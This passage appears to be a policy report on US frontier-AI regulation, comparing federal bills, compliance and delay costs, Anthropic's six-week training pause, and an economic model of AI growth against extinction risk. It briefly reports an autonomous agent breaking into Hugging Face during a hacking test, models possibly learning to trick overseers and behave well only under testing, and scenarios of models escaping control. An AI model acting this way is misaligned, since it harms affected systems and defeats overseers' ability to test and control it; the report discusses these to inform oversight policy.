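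The delay did not apply to the safety duties for frontier models, so it is not evidence that those duties were unworkable. Without standards, a company making recruitment software would have had to guess what regulators wanted and perhaps redesign its product later. The delay spared it that expense, but people applying for jobs and loans have to wait longer for protection. Companies that had already spent money preparing for 2026 also gained less from doing so early. California avoided the problem of missing standards by letting each developer write its own framework, but this means SB 53 sets no common standard.

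### What compliance costs

The best-known official estimates of the cost of AI regulation concern high-risk uses, not frontier models. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000–7,000 to make a €170,000 high-risk system comply, plus €3,000–7,500 to have it checked, for a total of 5–9% of the system's price. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality-management system would cost €193,000–330,000 for a company that did not already have one. A large supplier can spread this over many products, but for a start-up it could cost more than the product itself.

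These figures are a poor guide to the cost of the frontier laws. The Commission calculated them before the final text existed and ChatGPT appeared, and based them on an average system that cost far less to build than a frontier model. They also depend on what companies would have done anyway. A bank that already tests its software thoroughly will spend less on compliance than one starting from nothing.

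There is no comparably detailed public estimate for SB 53, RAISE or SB 315. If a developer needed 25 extra staff at $400,000 a year each and spent another $5 million a year on audits, fees and lawyers, the total would be $15 million a year. That is 3% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, 0.15% for one with revenue of $10 billion, and 75% for a start-up with revenue of $20 million. The staff numbers are guesses, but the fixed cost would have to be very large to threaten the companies that bear the full duties.

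Delay could cost those companies far more. If a developer with revenue of $10 billion expects a new model to raise its sales by 10%, each month of delay costs it about $83 million in revenue, over five times the assumed yearly cost of compliance. This may be one reason some developers accepted laws based on disclosure after the industry had fought SB 1047, which could have blocked a release that posed an unreasonable risk. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and OpenAI's for SB 315 suggest that both companies consider the cost manageable. Their support is weaker evidence about smaller rivals, which might find the same duties harder to afford.

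### Effects on investment and safety

No published study appears to have measured how these laws have affected investment, release dates or safety practice. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the main duties in New York and Illinois have not begun. The effects will be hard to measure even later, because the laws apply to almost every major developer that offers its models in those states, which leaves few similar companies outside the rules for comparison.

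Some evidence suggests that companies have changed the documents they publish. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the requirements of all three states, according to Mondaq. But California's legislature had already found that the major developers were publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them gave enough information. OpenAI's framework therefore does not show that the company has tested its models more thoroughly or postponed a release because of the laws.

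Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must produce yearly summaries of critical safety incidents. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. If California's summaries list no incidents, developers may have prevented them or failed to report them, or thefts and failures may have occurred without injuring anyone.

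## Bills to let the US government review and block AI models

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois leave the decision to release an AI model to the company that made it. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the federal government block a dangerous model, and Anthropic had sent its own draft to a few congressional offices. The proposals differ most on who bears the burden of proof. One bill would require approval before release, as the law already does for new drugs. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could release a model unless officials persuaded a federal judge that it posed an imminent risk of disaster.

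CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models. Federal officials later became more worried about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

### Three bills and a company's draft

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who judges safety | What the developer must show | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for larger companies | Private verifiers licensed by the government | That its safety framework is adequate | Commerce Secretary |
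| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Independent verifiers, under a new regulator | Enough to win approval for release | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the company | That the model meets government safety standards | Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | That it has tested the model and published its plans and results | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

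Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. In that version, the size threshold counts both the original training and any later "substantial modification" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising federal proposal because verifiers would judge each very large developer's framework and Congress would not have to write technical standards into law.

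The July version would have overridden state laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November revision would keep any that protect people better, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not formally backed the revision.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three bills in Congress because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, which they think would put the Trump administration's current approach into law.

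Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, as the strongest of the bills. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers almost at once.

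Anthropic's coverage test includes rich companies with little revenue, which the state laws miss. It uses the $1 billion research-spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan gave as an example in their paper on regulating companies instead of models. Ramakrishnan nevertheless called the draft "astonishingly bad", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Most critics objected to how hard it would be to stop a model under the draft.

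None of the four bills is close to becoming law. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte had hoped for a House vote in December on a package that could include the FRONTIER Act. Bills that have not passed by early January lapse with the old Congress. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation in favour of voluntary commitments, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

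### Stopping a model, and appealing

The federal government has already stopped two models without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic cut off all access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the Trump administration had imposed export controls on them. The Cato Institute complained that officials gave no public explanation and said Congress should do more to protect speech. The administration lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

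Anthropic's draft would make such a halt much harder. Only the Commerce Department could seek one, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the test would be a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

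The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the aim was to let the department block a model with dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards, using an evaluator's assessment to support its case.

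There is a reasonable argument for involving a judge. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, but he acknowledges that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse an emergency shutdown power. However, a court new to a technical dispute may need weeks to understand it. Congress could avoid much of that problem by letting the Commerce Secretary halt a model for, say, 14 days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

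Under the other three proposals, a company could normally challenge an order under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on suing federal agencies. The court would decide whether officials had acted lawfully and had good reasons, usually without making its own judgement of the model. This standard favours the government, and the model could stay off the market while the case continued. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process alongside strong oversight.

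A deadline for the reviewer may matter more to investors than the right to appeal. A company still waiting for an answer has no refusal to challenge, and a lawsuit over the delay may last longer than the review. The FDA's target review times and the NRC's new 18-month limit address this problem, though they risk rushing decisions.

The penalty for ignoring an order also has to be large enough to deter developers. PRIA, a service that summarises legislation, reports that the FRONTIER Act as introduced included civil penalties of up to $10 million and prison terms of up to ten years. A developer that expects a new model to bring in an extra $83 million a month would earn $10 million in four days, so the threat of prison would probably deter its executives more than the fine. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would impose fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

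### One model under two bills

The developer in the earlier example loses $83 million in sales for each month that its new model is late. Suppose that its own safety tests take 60 days, that it spends $100 million a month on research staff and their computing, and that the new model would make that research 20% more productive. Each month that staff cannot use the model would then waste about $20 million.

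The table shows how Anthropic's draft and the SAFE AI Act would apply to this model. The review times are assumptions, chosen to show where a company would lose money. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators are assumed to take 30 days to clear the model for internal use and to finish their release tests a month after the company finishes its own.

| Step | Anthropic's draft | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
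| Training ends | Staff start using the model on day 0 | Staff wait until day 30, which costs $20 million in lost research |
| Release | Day 60, with a published report | Day 90, which costs $83 million in lost sales |
| Cost of waiting | None | About $103 million |
| If testers find a serious flaw on day 50 | They must tell the Commerce Department by day 53 if the risk is imminent, but the release can go ahead unless a judge stops it | The company fixes the flaw and repeats the tests, so release moves to day 150 and costs another $167 million |

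The last row shows the benefit of the extra cost. Under Anthropic's draft, an order would come on day 88, four weeks after the release, if the Commerce Department took two weeks to prepare its case and the judge took three weeks to rule. A judge might act within days in an emergency, and many companies would hold back a model that their own evaluator considered an imminent danger. But a company that had published the model's weights at release could not take them back.

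If reducing the risk of disaster is the review's only benefit, it must lower the chance of a $1 billion disaster by about 10 percentage points to be worth $103 million. For a $100 billion disaster, about 0.1 points would be enough. The company's loss is an imperfect measure of society's loss, because some customers would use an older model or a competitor's, while others might lose far more than they would have paid.

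Interest is only a small part of the cost of delaying a model, unlike at a half-built reactor. If training used $140 million of computing, a month's delay at a 12% cost of capital would add $1.4 million. The main loss is extra revenue, because a model is better than its competitors for only a short time. A reactor can sell electricity for 60 years, and a new drug usually has years of patent protection left after approval. If a better model comes out after six months, a 30-day delay removes a sixth of the time the first model has to earn that revenue, and an 18-month review like the NRC's would end a year after the better model came out.

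### Does approval suit AI?

Daniel Carpenter, one of the researchers who studied the FDA's review deadlines, wrote *An FDA for AI?* (2024) with Carson Ezell. They concluded that simply copying approval regulation would suit frontier AI poorly, because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread, and several parties share the work of building and running a system. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

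The history of drug and reactor licensing suggests five conditions for approval to work:

- **The product stays the same after approval.** A tablet does, but developers revise their models and customers connect them to new tools. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes further training, yet a model can become more dangerous without any, for example when someone gives it access to a laboratory's equipment.
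- **Tests predict what will happen in use.** Evaluators can check whether a model helps with a known type of cyberattack. They cannot run a randomised trial of whether it will escape control. Some AI company employees also fear that the newest models are learning to trick the people overseeing them, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and a model that could do this might behave well only during the test.
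- **Little harm can happen before approval.** A reactor cannot melt down before it has fuel, and an early drug trial exposes a few dozen people. An AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.
- **The regulator can find and stop unapproved products.** This is fairly easy while a model needs a huge computing centre and only a handful of companies can train one. It becomes almost impossible once the weights are public.
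- **The regulator has enough qualified people to judge the evidence.** The United States does not yet have them for AI, though it could pay for more.

A good AI review could be much shorter than a drug trial. A cancer trial may take years, but evaluators can put thousands of questions to a model in a day and repeat the test after every change.

The weakness of current tests is an argument both for and against requiring approval. Companies ran much better drug trials after 1962 because they could not sell a drug without them, and an approval requirement would give AI developers a similar reason to pay for better safety tests. But approval based on a bad test can create false confidence, as it did with the 737 MAX.

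Comparisons with nuclear power can mislead in the same way. Writers have used the industry as a model for AI liability, insurance and self-regulation, and Cimino cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for federal law that overrides state safety rules. But the Act let the federal government refuse a reactor a licence, while Anthropic's draft would override some state rules without giving any regulator that power. Cimino has since promised to narrow the draft's effect on state law. The SAFE AI Act follows nuclear practice more closely in its use of on-site inspectors, which the NRC also stations at working plants. Continuing inspection suits AI models better than a single decision on release, because the models keep changing.

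### How much risk is too much

An approval system also needs a standard for deciding when a product is safe enough. Regulators in other industries have set numerical limits, though on different things.

| Field | Threshold | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear safety | 1 in a million a year | A member of the public's chance of death that counts as broadly acceptable |
| US airliner design | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | Chance of a failure that would destroy the plane |
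| US medicines | 2.5% per trial | Chance that a useless drug passes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Size of disaster that can justify a halt |

The AI threshold specifies how large a disaster must be but not how likely it must be. If officials think a model has a 5% chance of contributing to a deadly cyberattack within six months, a judge would have to decide whether that risk is "foreseeable" and near-term. Two judges could reasonably disagree, so a developer could not predict the ruling.

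Borrowing a number from another industry would not solve this. The British figure is meant for someone who lives near a hazardous site. If each of about 340 million Americans faced a one-in-a-million risk every year, the expected toll would be about 340 deaths a year. A model with a 1% yearly chance of killing 34,000 people would meet that standard, but few people would call it acceptable. A limit for AI would have to account for how many people one failure could kill at once.

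It would also have to be something evaluators can measure. Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from the records of thousands of valves, but nobody has comparable records of AI disasters. Verifiers will probably have to test for particular abilities, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and judge whether the safeguards hold. The FRONTIER Act leaves that judgement to the verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government set the standard. Companies can plan for a government standard more easily if it exists before training begins, because writing it after a model is finished has the same effect as changing the rules for a half-built reactor.

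### Models in use before release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast, the attack began during an internal test of the agent's hacking ability and involved an unreleased model.

A licence for release, like the one in the MONITOR Act, would have come too late to prevent the break-in. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced two days after the disclosure, would not have covered it either, because the bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally, but the break-in happened during a test. To prevent a similar one, evaluators would also have to check that the company could contain the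 model while they tested it. Hashim, who criticises most of Anthropic's draft, praises its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Requiring approval only for release could make matters worse. A developer waiting for a licence for its best model could use that model to help design the next one, with less outside scrutiny than customers would provide. The company might then release only weaker models and keep the strongest for itself. This is why the SAFE AI Act covers internal use, and why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period before developers use a powerful model to help build its successor.

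Reviewing internal use is also more intrusive. Researchers constantly try out unfinished versions of a model, and if each one needed approval, the $20 million loss in the example could recur every few weeks. A rule that applied only when a version passed a set level of ability would cost less, but it would rely on the company to notice and report this, which is a good reason to have outsiders on site.

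### Who would do the assessing

All four proposals need people who understand frontier models well enough to find flaws that the developers missed. Most of these people work for AI developers, and the government has little money to hire them. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Congress's spending package for 2026 allowed up to $10 million for CAISI. The draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

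A rough calculation suggests that the larger sum, $100 million, might be enough. The forecasts for the state laws imply that about 170 more models will cross the compute threshold between 2027 and 2030, or 57 a year. If ten people spent two months on each model, the reviews would need 95 full-time staff. At $400,000 a year each, $10 million would pay for 25 people and $100 million for 250. But some of the money would have to go on computing, and the government may struggle to offer such salaries. The NRC's loss of its most experienced staff shows that an agency with a clear mission can still lack the people to carry it out.

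Private verifiers would ease the shortage, but their independence depends on who chooses and pays them. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI governance group Fathom, wants a competitive market, but one in which verifiers are accountable for real-world outcomes (statement carried by Capitol Releases).

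As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers under conflict-of-interest rules and have Congress's audit office monitor whether there were enough of them. Licensing keeps out the worst firms, but a developer can still pick the most lenient licensed one. Developers could instead pay a levy to the regulator, which would assign each developer a verifier. Drug companies already fund the FDA through fees without choosing who reviews their drugs.

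Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. If several developers cannot meet the deadline because there are too few qualified auditors, Congress would have a good reason to phase in its own requirements, starting with the most capable models.

### Two kinds of capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He meant that the company was encouraging strict rules that would burden start-ups. A year later, safety advocates accused Anthropic of promoting rules that were too weak. Mowshowitz wrote that the company seemed to worry more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about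 the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

Both accusations could be true, because a large company gains from rules that keep out new competitors and from rules that don't restrict its own decisions. The usual reply to the first accusation is that the bills spare small companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes requirements that depend on a developer's size, and Anthropic's draft exempts companies below its revenue and spending thresholds.

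These exemptions protect most start-ups, but not one that is trying to catch up with the leaders. If it spends $50 million a month and has nothing else to sell, a two-month wait for approval would cost its investors $100 million, whereas an established developer could keep selling its previous model. The start-up's investors would also worry more about a refusal, because they could lose everything. A fixed deadline and early advice from the regulator, like the advice TerraPower received before it applied to build its reactor, would help such a company more than they would help Anthropic or OpenAI.

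The second kind of capture is harder to prevent, since officials need the companies' expertise to write sensible rules. Anthropic's support for a rule is weak evidence either that it is harmful or that it is adequate. Rules are better judged by what their text would do, and on that basis the critics have a strong case against the version that leaked in October. It would have overridden state frontier laws and given the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or models. Cimino acknowledged that parts of it needed to change and said it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted in law.

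### Foreign competitors

The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive. Representative Erin Houchin complained more narrowly in June that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could leave the country behind China. She later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, so her objection was to inconsistent rules, not federal review. The SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revision would both let states go further than the federal rules, which would give up some of the uniformity Houchin wanted.

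Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues in *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because people accept a powerful technology once they trust its controls. The nuclear industry's troubles after Three Mile Island give this some support. A serious AI disaster might similarly set American developers back further than routine reviews would.

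Schiff replies that a company that takes more care than its competitors risks falling behind, so he doubts that voluntary promises will last. A law that binds every company removes that risk. But an American law cannot bind a Chinese company's work in China. The FRONTIER Act's definition would cover a foreign developer that did business in the United States, though officials could do little about one that only put its model weights online.

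The closer foreign competitors are, the more a review would help them. If they are six months behind, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of the American lead, and a six-month review uses up all of it. A competitor that steals a model's weights catches up at once, however long the review takes. If evaluators also checked the developer's security, the review could make theft less likely, which would make up for some of the lead lost to the delay.

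## Anthropic's delay and the price of slowing AI development

Anthropic has given up part of its lead without waiting for Congress. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, though safety research is exempt.

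Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the delay was only a natural gap between training runs. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Independent evaluators now work inside the company and could confirm the dates.

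### The proposed speed limit

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* supports the letter on the grounds that companies and governments will be unable to coordinate later if they do not prepare now.

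Amodei went further in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed putting outside evaluators in every frontier company, coordinating the pace of development among democratic countries, and then seeking an agreement with China. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

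His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would bar a developer from using a much more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing it. A government agency could extend the wait. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. The government could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities, a much broader power than it would have had under Anthropic's leaked draft bill.

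### What idle computers would cost

Anthropic can afford a short delay. It listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But it also expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, according to a confidential prospectus described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report from September. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

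The total has since grown. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the filing of 10 November listed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total was subject to conditions such as financing or to rights to end the contract. For example, Anthropic can leave its agreement with SpaceX at 90 days' notice from March, but must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for capacity it does not use.

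If the $70.7 billion is spread evenly over the year, six weeks of computing costs $8.2 billion. The table shows how much of that the company would waste under different assumptions. Anthropic has not published how much capacity it had set aside for the new model, so the one-quarter share is a guess.

| Effect of the six-week delay | Wasted spending |
|---|---|
| All of Anthropic's computers stand idle | $8.2 billion |
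| A quarter stand idle | $2.0 billion |
| The same quarter are freed, but Anthropic finds other work for 90% of them | $0.2 billion |

The last row is the most realistic because chips that are not training the next Claude can serve customers or run other experiments. Anthropic says customers consistently want more computing than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It was so short of capacity in the third quarter that it bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which helped turn an operating profit into a $567 million loss, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The figures in the table may also be too high because Anthropic's capacity is still growing. In the first half of 2026 it spent only $8.95 billion on computing, or about $2.1 billion every six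 weeks.

Lost sales probably matter more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would raise sales by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $800 million. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If competitors do not slow down, a six-week delay could use up almost a quarter of the six months in which a new model earns most of its money.

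A long pause would be far more expensive. At least 66% of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If the company stopped all this work for a year and found no other use for the machines, it would waste about $47 billion. At the end of September, before the share offering, it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive the year.

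The following years would be harder. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the spending due by the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. If that includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the rest averages about $117 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic needs much higher sales to pay for the computing it has ordered, and new models have produced most of its sales so far. It could still stop, though each of these contracts makes stopping more expensive.

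Investors did not seem to mind a six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors approved, because the prospectus had already mentioned the delay and index funds had to buy the shares that day, when MSCI added them to its global indexes.

### A delay of two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the effect is small because Anthropic has delayed one training run without stopping its research. Staff can keep improving their methods and running experiments, and the model they start training in January can use what they learn during the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

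A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a wait after each one slows the whole sequence. The table gives the project's median estimates.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
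| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These numbers come from a model of something that has never happened, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. The second row also assumes that the wait covers every small improvement, but Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities. Companies might therefore avoid the wait by improving their models in many small steps.

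The estimate of two to three days covers only part of the benefit of Anthropic's delay. Amodei said the purpose was to improve security and alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) before the new model existed. The six-week delay will have been worthwhile if better security stops a thief from copying the model's weights, even if AI progresses just as fast, but Anthropic will have gained almost nothing if the new safeguards do not work.

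### Stopping alone

Critics who want a real slowdown accuse Anthropic of racing towards the technology it warns about. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

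Amodei answers that a careful company at the front of the field can make others more careful. For instance, job candidates tell competitors that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and the competitors then adopt it. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

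A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put rough numbers on this position. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads and 60% if someone else does. If Anthropic stopped alone, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 20 percentage points. This assumes the 60% would stay the same after Anthropic stopped. If Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry, its withdrawal might raise that figure, and if it rose to 80%, stopping would make no difference. Mowshowitz makes this objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic draws others into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for better safety. Even with Anthropic leading, the commenter's numbers leave a 20% chance of disaster, which is an argument for slowing every company together.

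Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams.

Opponents of any slowdown first cite foreign competition, and Amodei himself estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times newspaper also attacked the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Trump's objection is strongest against a pause that binds only Americans, but the Chinese reaction suggests that a joint pause would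 be hard to negotiate.

Others distrust the people who would enforce the limit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't address how to control the officials who could shut it down (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). A fixed waiting period would give officials less discretion than a licence, but letting them extend it would restore some of that discretion.

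The last objection is that delay postpones AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Economists have tried to estimate how much danger such benefits would justify.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can use advanced AI for as many years as it likes and then stop. While it uses AI, consumption grows at a rate g, but each year there is also a chance δ that AI kills everyone. After T years, people have survived with probability e^(−δT), and their consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level. Society chooses T to get the highest expected welfare:

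expected welfare = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here c₀ is consumption at the start and u is the welfare people get from it. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than g ÷ δ years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life at about 6 years of consumption for Americans today. With growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, g ÷ δ is 10, so society should start using AI. It should stop when people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years of consumption.

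How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. A higher γ also means greater aversion to risk.

| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
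| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

So people who agree completely about the technology can disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three or a one-in-fifty chance of extinction. The assumed danger matters just as much. At a yearly risk of 2%, g ÷ δ falls to 5, and society should never start, whatever γ is.

If γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, so people would accept at most a 14% chance of extinction, even in return for infinite consumption. The 20% chance of disaster in the commenter's example is above that limit, if disaster means extinction.

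Jones's answer changes if AI also lengthens lives, because an extra year of life does not lose its value as people get richer. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and changed nothing else, someone who valued all those years equally would accept up to a 50% chance of dying immediately. A person's view of AI risk may therefore depend heavily on whether they expect AI to cure diseases or only to make goods cheaper.

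The same approach gives a rough estimate of how much a delay must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. Someone with 40 years to live who values each year at six years' consumption values their remaining life at 240 years' consumption. Putting off 10% growth by one year lowers their consumption by about 10% in each of the 40 years, a total loss of four years' consumption. If γ is 1 and they do not discount the future, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by about 1.7 percentage points. A six-week delay would have to cut it by 0.2 points, and a delay of two to three days by about one in 9,000.

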